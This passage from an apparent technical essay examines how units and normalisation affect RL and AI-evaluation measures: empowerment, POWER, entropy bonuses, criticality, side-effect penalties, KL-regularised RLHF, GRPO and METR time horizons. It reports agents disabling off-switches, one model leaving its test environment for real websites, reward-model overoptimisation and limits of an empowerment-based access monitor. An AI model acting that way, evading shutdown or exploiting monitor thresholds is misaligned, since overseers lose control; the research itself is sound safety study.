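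In the same kind of grid, removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced an agent's effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, and its reward fell too. Among four language models tested on three kinds of websites, those with higher empowerment estimates also tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The researchers found no such relationship on a fourth kind, a shopping site, possibly because its tasks required more reasoning about prices than navigation.

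Some models got high estimates from behaviour that did not help with their tasks. On an imitation of Reddit, one model left the test environment for real websites in 40 percent of its runs, which raised its estimate. In a customer-service test with success rates of 3 to 7 percent, the smallest model had the highest estimate because it invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. These messages count as effects of its actions under the definition, but they have little to do with useful control.

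The test most relevant to safety required an agent to find a username and password and log in to an administrator's page. The agent succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. A monitor could therefore use empowerment, instead of a list of forbidden steps, to detect that an agent is gaining access. But exact mutual information cannot be negative, so the −0.09 comes from errors in the estimate. These errors may differ between environments, so it is risky to set one alarm threshold in bits for all of them.

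### POWER and its normalisation

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure control by how well an agent could pursue many different goals. They use the measure to prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. POWER, as they write it, is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

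where V*(s) is the highest return an agent can obtain from state s, R(s) is the reward for being there at the start, and the average covers a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The discounted weights of all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the inverse turns the remaining return into an average reward per step. Without this factor, the value would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

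Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of the two rewards.

Duplicating an action does not change POWER, which depends only on which states the agent can visit and when, but duplicating a state does. If a designer describes one of the two states as two separate rooms with independent rewards, the agent chooses the best of three states and its POWER rises to 3/4.

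POWER is also measured in units of reward, since its normalisation removes only the effect of the number of future steps. With rewards from 0 to 10, the values become 5 and 6.67. To remove the units, one could subtract the average reward from POWER and divide the result by the difference between the average highest reward in the environment and the average reward. In an environment with three states, the agent with two options would then score (2/3 − 1/2) ÷ (3/4 − 1/2) = 0.67 on any reward scale. But adding six states that the agent cannot reach would lower its score to 0.42.

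A normalised measure still depends on the choice of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution over reward functions contains only a reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. They therefore look for statements that hold for most distributions.

### Continuous actions and soft actor-critic

For continuous actions such as forces, entropy is calculated from probability densities instead of probabilities, so its value depends on the unit. If a controller chooses a force evenly between −1 and 1 newtons, the entropy is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In millinewtons, the range is 2,000 units wide and the entropy is about 11 bits. Multiplying an action by a positive number c adds log₂ c to its entropy. Divergence doesn't change, because it depends on the ratio of two densities, and c cancels in that ratio. A controller that chooses evenly from only a quarter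 of the range has a divergence of 2 bits from one that chooses evenly from the whole range, in either unit.

The difference matters for soft actor-critic, a widely used learning method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward to encourage exploration. The temperature is the size of this bonus in points of reward per nat of entropy. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) adjusts the temperature automatically so that the policy's average entropy meets a target. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the method converts actions to a range from −1 to 1, and the usual target is minus the number of action dimensions.

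For a one-dimensional action, the target is −1 nat, the entropy of a uniform choice over an interval of width 0.37, or 18 percent of the range from −1 to 1. If a programmer lets the same action run from −10 to 10 and keeps the target, the interval covers only 1.8 percent of the range, so the controller explores far less. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) describes the opposite problem. When the range is −0.005 to 0.005, even a uniform choice over all of it has an entropy of only −4.6 nats, so the controller can never reach the target and the temperature grows without limit.

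Mohammadpour and colleagues argue that a robot's best policy should not change when engineers measure its acceleration in feet per minute squared instead of metres per second squared. This change adds 9.4 nats to the policy's entropy. They propose setting the target entropy at a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest reasonable entropy to the entropy of completely random choice. If both limits move with the unit, the target moves with them and the behaviour stays the same. Fixed targets and schedules are still in use. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training to make the policy less random.

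An entropy bonus also makes an agent favour states with many actions. In an example from Mohammadpour and colleagues, an agent can take a direct path or first go to a junction with n further paths, all for the same reward. It takes the direct path with probability 1/(n + 1), which is only 1% when n is 99. The researchers correct this by dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there, which makes the probability of the direct path 1/3 for any n. With a fixed temperature, this version did at least as well as the ordinary one on a set of simulated robots, and often better.

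The remedy makes the bonus comparable between states with different numbers of actions, but it doesn't remove the effect of duplicate actions. Suppose going earns 1 point, staying earns 0 and the temperature is 1. Under the ordinary method, the agent goes 73 percent of the time when "go" has one name and 89 percent when it has three. With the remedy, the figures are 67 and 92 percent, so the duplicates have a larger effect. A designer could instead penalise divergence from a reference policy that gives "go" a probability of one half, split among its names. The agent then goes 73 percent of the time, however many names there are.

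### Criticality and safety margins

Random actions can also help identify the moments when a mistake would do the most harm. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) defines the criticality of a moment as the average discounted return an agent loses if it acts at random for the next n steps and then returns to its policy. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which the loss stays within a chosen tolerance with high confidence, usually 95 percent.

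Calculating criticality requires many simulations from the same moment, which is too slow while the agent is running. The researchers therefore use a quick substitute, such as the gap between the agent's estimates for its best and worst actions. They use 1,000 simulated episodes to learn which safety margin goes with each value of the substitute.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player's ship can be destroyed. With a tolerance of 1 point, one agent's margin averaged 9.2 random actions overall, but only 2.5 one step before the ship was destroyed. At that step, the substitute measure was in its highest 5 percent of values in 47 percent of cases for this agent, and in 22 percent for a second agent. The researchers suggest that supervising 5 percent of decisions could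 prevent almost half of the first agent's losses. They did not test such supervision, and a warning one step before destruction may come too late.

The researchers see it as an advantage that criticality is measured in reward units, because users can interpret these within their own application. However, the units make comparisons between applications difficult, and the list of actions and the time step also affect the result. Grushin and colleagues note that a random action is less likely to match the agent's own choice when there are more actions on the list.

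A robot must hold a brake for 100 seconds, choosing "hold" or "release" every 0.1 seconds. It loses 1 point for each second the brake is off, or 10 points per second during a ten-second descent. Ten random actions during the descent leave the brake off for half a second on average, so the robot loses 5 points and the criticality is 5. Making all rewards ten times as large raises the criticality to 50. With the original rewards, listing "hold" under three names lowers it to 2.5, because random actions then release the brake only a quarter of the time. Shortening the steps to 0.05 seconds, with the original two actions, also gives 2.5, because ten actions last only half as long.

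The safety margin changes in a similar way. With a tolerance of 1 point for the average loss, the robot can take two random actions in the original version, none in the version with larger rewards, and four in the versions with three names or shorter steps. Multiplying the margin by the step length gives 0.2 seconds whether the robot takes two actions of 0.1 seconds or four of 0.05 seconds. An engineer can compare this with the time a human supervisor needs to react.

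Grushin and colleagues do not normalise criticality, but one could fix the duration of the random behaviour in seconds and divide the resulting loss by the loss from acting at random for the whole episode. In the original version, acting at random throughout loses 95 points, 45 outside the descent and 50 during it. One second of random behaviour in the descent loses 5 of these points, or 5.3 percent. An average second accounts for 1 percent, so this one is about five times as critical.

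The table shows this share under each change. The last column applies it to a different kind of harm. The penalty there is always 1 point per second with the brake off, plus 100 points if the brake is off for the whole of one particular fifth of a second, because a load then falls. The random behaviour covers exactly that fifth of a second.

| Version | Ten random actions in the descent (points) | Share of total loss, one random second | Share of total loss, falling load |
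|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5.3% | 33% |
| Rewards ten times as large | 50 | 5.3% | 33% |
| Three names for "hold" | 2.5 | 5.3% | 20% |
| Steps of 0.05 seconds | 2.5 | 5.3% | 11% |
| All three changes | 12.5 | 5.3% | 1.7% |

The share works when each moment of error does damage separately, because the list of actions then affects both parts of the ratio equally. It fails for the falling load, where only several errors in a row do serious harm. In the original version, two random actions in a row both release the brake with probability 1/4. With three names for "hold", that probability falls to 1/16. With shorter steps, four actions in a row must release the brake, which also has probability 1/16.

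To avoid this, an evaluator can define the disturbance by its physical effect. For example, the test could leave the brake on or off for a fifth of a second at a time, with equal probability. If one of these intervals coincides with the dangerous one, its share of the total loss is 50 percent in every version. The evaluator then has to justify the length and probability of the disturbance, ideally using records of how real controllers fail.

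The share also fails if the agent's own policy is dangerous. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that criticality can be low when the agent is already making a mistake. They found that the substitute often stays high in these cases because it reflects what the agent has learned from similar situations. In the brake example, suppose the robot releases the brake throughout the descent and holds it otherwise. It loses 100 points per episode, 5 more than a robot that acts at random. One second of random behaviour in the descent would save 5 points, so the criticality is −5. Acting at random for the whole episode would also save 5 points, so the share is 100 percent, which wrongly suggests that the robot's own choices in that second were all that prevented disaster. If we instead divide by the 95 points that a robot that always holds the brake would lose by acting at random, we get −5.3 percent,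 and the minus sign shows that acting at random would be safer than following the policy.

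## Penalty weights and the units they carry

Designers often want an agent to earn reward while avoiding something that the reward leaves out, such as damage to its surroundings. The usual method is to have the agent maximise

reward − weight × penalty.

A penalty weight has units of reward per unit of penalty. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points per parcel, and the penalty counts the seconds it spends blocking a doorway. With a weight of 0.1, the robot will block the doorway for up to 100 seconds to deliver one more parcel. If a second team uses the same weight but awards 1 point per parcel, the limit falls to 10 seconds. If a third team keeps the weight and the 10 points but records blocking in minutes, the limit rises to 100 minutes. Readers therefore need to know both scales to interpret a published weight of 0.1.

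### Attainable utility preservation

A robot that earns points only for reaching a shelf may knock over a vase on the way. Nobody can list every possible kind of damage in advance, so researchers have looked for a general measure of side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent receives

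R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted return the agent could still get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s.

Suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 60 and 40 if the robot does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the robot cannot retrieve it, changes them to 57 and 20. The changes add up to 23, and dividing by 100 gives 0.23. Pushing the crate aside changes the values to 58 and 39, which gives only 0.03. The formula counts increases as well as decreases because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

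The division removes the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards. Doubling all of them doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the penalty stays the same. The fraction has no units, so λ has the same units as the task reward. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and λ by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

The fraction still depends on where the zero of the auxiliary rewards is set. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, adding 1 point to every auxiliary reward in an endless task adds 1 ÷ 0.004 = 250 points to every value. The differences in the numerator stay the same, but if the values in the denominator averaged 200, they now average 450, and the penalty falls by more than half. Another option in the paper is to divide by the penalty for some mild action. This removes the effect of the added constant too, because a penalty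 contains only differences.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, with 30 random auxiliary functions and a λ of 0.67. In each world the agent could earn 1 point and could cause one side effect, such as trapping a crate, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model got the best outcome in all five worlds, while an ordinary learner did so in two. A version that learned without a model succeeded in four, but disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1.

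When λ was above 1, however, the agent never reached a goal that ended the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the fraction equals 1 and the agent receives 1 − λ points for finishing. The threshold is 1 only because the goal is worth 1 point, and it would be 50 if the goal were worth 50 points. The researchers suggest lowering λ until the agent does something useful. The designer then doesn't have to guess a number in advance, but has to repeat the search whenever the reward scale changes.

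### A scaling term close to zero

Dividing by the auxiliary values causes trouble when they are small, as dividing by a random score near zero did in Freeway. The agent has to learn these values, so they contain errors. If the values add up to 100, an error of 0.5 in their differences changes the penalty by only 0.003 points at a λ of 0.67. But the values become small when someone is about to switch the agent off, because doing nothing then leaves it with almost no future reward of any kind. If they add up to 0.1, the same error changes the penalty by 3.4 points, more than the whole task is worth. The agent may then refuse even a useful last action, such as taking a pan off a hot stove. If the sum is exactly zero, the penalty is undefined and the designer needs a separate rule.

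The scaling term can also become too large. An agent that has acquired money or tools has high auxiliary values even if it does nothing next. If their sum rises from 100 to 1,000, the penalty for an action that changes them by 20 falls to a tenth of its previous size, so a powerful agent receives a smaller penalty for the same absolute change.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) drops the division and moves to SafeLife, a game on a large grid where patterns of cells grow and die. Without the division, λ has units of task reward per point of auxiliary value. The paper uses a single auxiliary reward function, the output of a small neural network trained to summarise the screen in one number. During training, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. If a programmer doubled the network's output, λ would have to end at 0.05 to have the same effect.

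The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that had nothing to do with its task. They tuned the settings on one of four tasks and reused them on the others. Side effects fell to 28 percent of the level for an agent trained without the penalty on the first task, and to 39, 63 and about 75 percent on the other three. The agent also earned 11 percent more reward on the task with 39 percent, but less on the task with 63 percent. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The same weight had quite different effects even within one game, and the useful range was narrow.

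### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a penalty that stays between 0 and 1 without a scaling term. They define the reachability of a state as 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and something in between if the journey takes time. The penalty compares the present state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its last action:

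(1/n) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

R(s; y) is the reachability of state y from state s, and the sum covers all n states. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability.

The weight still has units of reward. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 in each environment, where success was worth 50 points, and kept the one that performed best. They judged performance by a measure of the designer's true wishes that the agent could not see. Outside such tests, a designer who had this measure could use it as the reward. In the grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, where success was worth 1 point, relative reachability had a weight of 0.2, which is equivalent to a weight of 10 when success is worth 50 points.

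With the relative reachability penalty, the agent succeeded in three of those five worlds. In the other two, it interfered with the off-switch, and it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt but then put it back to break. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the baseline and to counting only losses. The baseline was the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, so the agent was penalised for the rescued vase at every step. With that baseline, halving the time step also roughly doubles the total penalty for a lasting change. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the vase intact when the baseline was the state that would exist if it had skipped only its last action, because it was then penalised for each change once.

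A bounded penalty is not necessarily proportional to the damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, and the list of states covers every combination of whole and broken ones. If we ignore travel time, breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all 100 gives a penalty of almost 1, so the penalty for breaking all 100 is only about twice the penalty for breaking one.

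The penalty also depends on how the designer lists the states. A robot that can stand in five places near one vase has ten states, and breaking the vase rules out five of them. If the designer also records which of four directions an unbroken vase faces, and the robot can turn it, there are 25 states and breaking the vase rules out 20. The penalty for breaking the same vase rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

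*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts while the agent operates, to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer chooses a tolerated rate instead of the weight. This rate does not depend on the reward scale, but someone has to report which outcomes were undesirable.

### Keeping a language model close to a reference

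Developers use the same kind of formula to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. The penalty is the language model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty's weight w has units of reward per nat.

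The best policy has a simple formula. Let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the reference model, π(y) its probability under the new policy and r(y) its reward. The objective is

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − w ln(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Now define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/w) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) gives r(y) = w ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + w ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

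w ln Z − w × (divergence of π from π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Reward and weight appear in π* only as the ratio r/w, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the weight by ten. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 10 percent of the time and answer B 90 percent, and A's reward is 1 point higher. With a weight of 0.5, the odds of A are e² ÷ 9 = 0.82, so the best policy gives A 45 percent of the time. If a programmer multiplies the rewards by ten and keeps the weight, the best policy gives B about once in 54 million responses.

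### The unit of a reward model

A reward model trained on preferences has a natural unit. Developers usually train it using the model of human choices described earlier, with the consistency β set to 1, so a difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the response with the higher reward. A difference of 1 means that people prefer that response about 73 percent of the time, a difference of 2 means 88 percent, and 3 means 95 percent. The units of two reward models are comparable only if their judges are equally consistent.

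This unit makes the weight easier to interpret. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and people prefer the first 73 percent of the time. With a weight of 1, the best policy also gives the first response 73 percent of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it gives the first response 99.995 percent of the time.

The zero of a preference reward remains arbitrary. Adding 5 points to the reward for every response to one question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, because Z absorbs the constant. But it changes the average reward over several questions, so "an average reward of 3" has no meaning on its own. Rewards from a programme that checks answers to mathematics problems have a different unit, one correct answer, and zero means no correct answers. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) uses a weight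 of 0.04 with this kind of reward, so that weight can't be compared directly with a weight of 0.04 on a preference reward.

The penalty also depends on the length of the response, because the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If the policy differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token, the total is 1 nat for 100 tokens and 10 nats for 1,000. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.1 to 1 point, while the response still receives only one reward. The same weight therefore holds each token of a long response closer to the reference. Averaging over tokens would avoid this, but the result would then depend on how the software splits text into tokens.

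### Reward against the square root of divergence

The formula for π* also shows how fast reward can rise as a policy moves away from its reference. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best policy then has an average reward higher by σ²/w, and its divergence is σ²/(2w²) nats. Combining the two gives

gain in reward = σ × √(2 × divergence).

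A divergence of 8 nats therefore gives a gain of four standard deviations, whatever the unit of reward. The gain is in the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for what people want.

Gao and colleagues measured the difference in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let one "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. As policies optimised these proxies, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

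gold reward = d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero, which removes the arbitrary zero. Setting the slope to zero shows that the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Multiplying the gold reward by ten multiplies both a and b by ten, so the peak stays at the same divergence.

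*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It fitted the curve to how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's responses. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well, so the evidence does not favour the logarithmic form over that alternative. Correcting for response length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

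The constants depend on the size of the reward model and on its training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't use the divergence at which one system began to get worse as a safe limit for another, even though both are in nats.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

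Many developers now avoid the arbitrary scale of the reward by using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. The model answers each question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Awarding 10 points per correct answer instead of 1, or adding 100 points to every answer, leaves the advantages unchanged.

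Liu and colleagues found that this division changes how much weight each question gets. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate the effect for answers that are either right or wrong. The size of the update for a question is proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO, and to its square without the division. The table applies this to groups of eight.

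| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Size of update, GRPO | Size of update, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In a group of eight, a question with one correct answer gets an update 66 percent as large as one with four, compared with 44 percent without the division. With large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on each question, instead of the average of p. An improvement from 0 to 10 percent on one question therefore counts about three times as much as one from 45 to 55 percent.

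On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7 percent of the training signal with the division and 13.9 percent without it. Whether this is a fault depends on the aim, since in their simulated training run GRPO improved on the hardest problems, while the version without the division made little progress on them. The weighting also depends on the group size. On average, a group of eight gives 93 percent of the update that a very large group would give for a problem the model solves half the time, but only 54 percent for a problem it solves 5 percent of the time.

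Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the meaning of the divergence weight. The version of GRPO in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) divides the rewards but not the divergence penalty. A weight of 0.04 then corresponds to 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 points per nat for an evenly split group, and to 0.013 for a group with one correct answer in eight. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on the questions that the model most consistently gets right or wrong.

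GRPO's original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a 100-token one does, so training favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five public implementations of an older method, PPO, whose formula does not contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where all texts have the same length.

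Dr. GRPO, an alternative to GRPO, removes both divisions. In a test with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even when reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy. GRPO's formula therefore caused part of the growth in length, which researchers had often taken as a sign that models were learning to reason. Removing the divisions can have little effect on accuracy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model of about 1 billion parameters scored 52.6 percent with the divisions, and 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two short runs without them.

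Correcting for length is hard because length and quality are related. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a learned score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit, but accuracy also fell, from 92 to 14 percent. The researchers then removed more and more of the score's dependence on length. Without correction, training shortened responses by 35 percent, and with the strongest correction it lengthened them by 34 percent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can redirect optimisation pressure towards another.

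### Fixed and moving divisors

Dividing all rewards by one fixed number only changes their unit. GRPO divides each question's rewards by their standard deviation, and attainable utility preservation divides each penalty by the future reward the agent expects from that state. These divisors vary between questions or states and change as the agent learns, so they remove the arbitrary scale but also alter what the agent learns to do.

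*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) links the distortion from GRPO's division by the spread to overconfident forecasts of uncertain events. To see how this can happen, suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Near a forecast of 90 percent, the reward pushes the forecast up with a strength of 1/0.9 when the event happens and down with a strength of 1/0.1 when it doesn't. Weighted by how often they occur, these pushes balance, so a 90 percent forecast is stable. Dividing by the spread makes the pushes equally strong. The upward pushes then outweigh the downward ones because they occur nine times as often, and the forecast drifts towards certainty.

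The division also removes information about how severe a mistake is. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two answers, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so they show only which answer got the higher reward. Larger groups have a similar problem. Suppose one of eight answers to a question contains a spelling mistake, with a penalty of 1 point, and one of eight answers to another question recommends a lethal dose of a medicine, with a penalty of 1,000 points. If the other answers have no penalties, both bad answers get an advantage of −2.65.

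Researchers more commonly compute the spread over a whole batch of questions, according to Liu and colleagues. Every question in the batch then has the same divisor, so the lethal dose counts a thousand times as much as the spelling mistake. But the divisor changes between batches, so the spelling mistake counts for far less when a lethal dose is in the same batch. A designer could instead measure the spread once, using the reference model and a fixed set of questions, and keep that number throughout training. The weight on the divergence would then keep its meaning, although the updates would shrink as the model's answers became more alike.

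## Task length measured in human working time

A point of reward has meaning only within its own task, but most people have some idea of what an hour of work is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures the abilities of AI agents in hours. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the time horizons of models released since 2019.

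### From human times to a horizon

In March 2026, METR's test suite contained about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people between one second and more than 20 hours. People work on a task under timed conditions, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

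probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

The odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The success curve is logistic in the logarithm of t. For an agent with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1, the odds are 4 to 1 (80 percent) on a one-hour task, 1 to 1 (50 percent) on a four-hour task, and 1 to 2 (33 percent) on an eight-hour task.

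METR explained in a January 2026 note that the horizon is the amount of human work an agent can replace with a 50 percent success rate, and that agents usually finish much faster than people do. A horizon of 4 hours therefore does not mean that the agent can work alone for 4 hours. We also cannot safely delegate every task below the horizon, because some work is only worth automating if the agent succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

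### Whose hours count

METR's testers are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If METR timed the best engineers instead, they would finish the tasks sooner and the same agents would have shorter horizons, much as a better Atari tester lowers every agent's percentage.

Testers' times also vary widely. METR estimated in a March 2026 note that 80 percent of individual times lie within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task's measured length therefore depends on how the times are averaged. If one tester takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2.5.

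METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, we know the task takes that person more than six hours. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) repeated METR's analysis with the failures included, and every horizon rose. An evaluator also has to decide how to score an agent that cheats.

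The choice of statistical method adds to the uncertainty. Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve falls below 50% success at a longer task length. The strongest models succeed at most tasks in the suite, so there are few results to show where their success rate falls below that level. The table lists the sizes of these effects.

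| Choice | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of human times | Average times about 25% longer | METR, January |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Human times all wrong by the typical spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter | ErnestScribbler |
| Removing the penalty on the slope | Recent models' horizons up to 20% shorter | METR, March |
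| Other reasonable curves | Recent models' horizons up to 35% shorter | METR, March |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | Recent models' horizons 10–15% shorter | METR, March |
| Using only unpublished tasks | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | METR, March |
| Visual computer use instead of software | Horizons 40–100 times shorter | METR, January |

The last row is much larger than the others. METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen often fail because they perceive it poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about 2 minutes. Any report of a horizon therefore needs to specify the kind of work as well as the group of people.

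In one case, better results led to a shorter horizon. When METR counted every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. A developer who fixed such mistakes could appear to have made the model worse.

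Errors in the human times probably also lengthen the horizons of the strongest models, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without error. This suggested that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25 to 40 percent shorter, but the extrapolation is very uncertain. Adding as much error as the data probably already contain had no effect in some simulations and lengthened the horizon by 150 percent in others.

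METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Long tasks are scarce, and their human completion times are more often guesses.

### The doubling time

METR puts more weight on the trend than on any single horizon. Its January note gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and recent models have followed a faster trend of about four months. The doubling time comes from ratios of horizons, so the unit of human work cancels. If METR replaced its testers with people twice as fast at everything, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

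An error that grows with task length does not cancel out of the doubling time. Suppose the recorded time is c × tᵃ, where t is the true time and c and a are constants. METR's formula then gives a horizon of c × hᵃ instead of the true horizon h. If the true horizon doubles every D months, the recorded one is multiplied by 2ᵃ in that time, so it doubles every D/a months, which depends on a but not on c.

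For example, suppose one agent's true horizon is 1 hour in January, and a new agent's is 8 hours a year later. The horizon has doubled three times, or once every four months. Now suppose METR gives its longer tasks to stronger testers, so it records 1 hour for a one-hour task but only 4 hours for an eight-hour task. The recorded horizon goes from 1 hour to 4, so it doubles only every six months.

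METR argued in its January note that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. If the longest tasks are recorded as twice as long as they should be relative to the shortest, and the error builds up evenly, a is about 1.075 and a four-month doubling time becomes 3.7 months. But the same factor of two matters more over a short stretch of the trend, as in the example. Tom Cunningham, also at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

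In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, ErnestScribbler could not use the public data to test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which is the error in the example.

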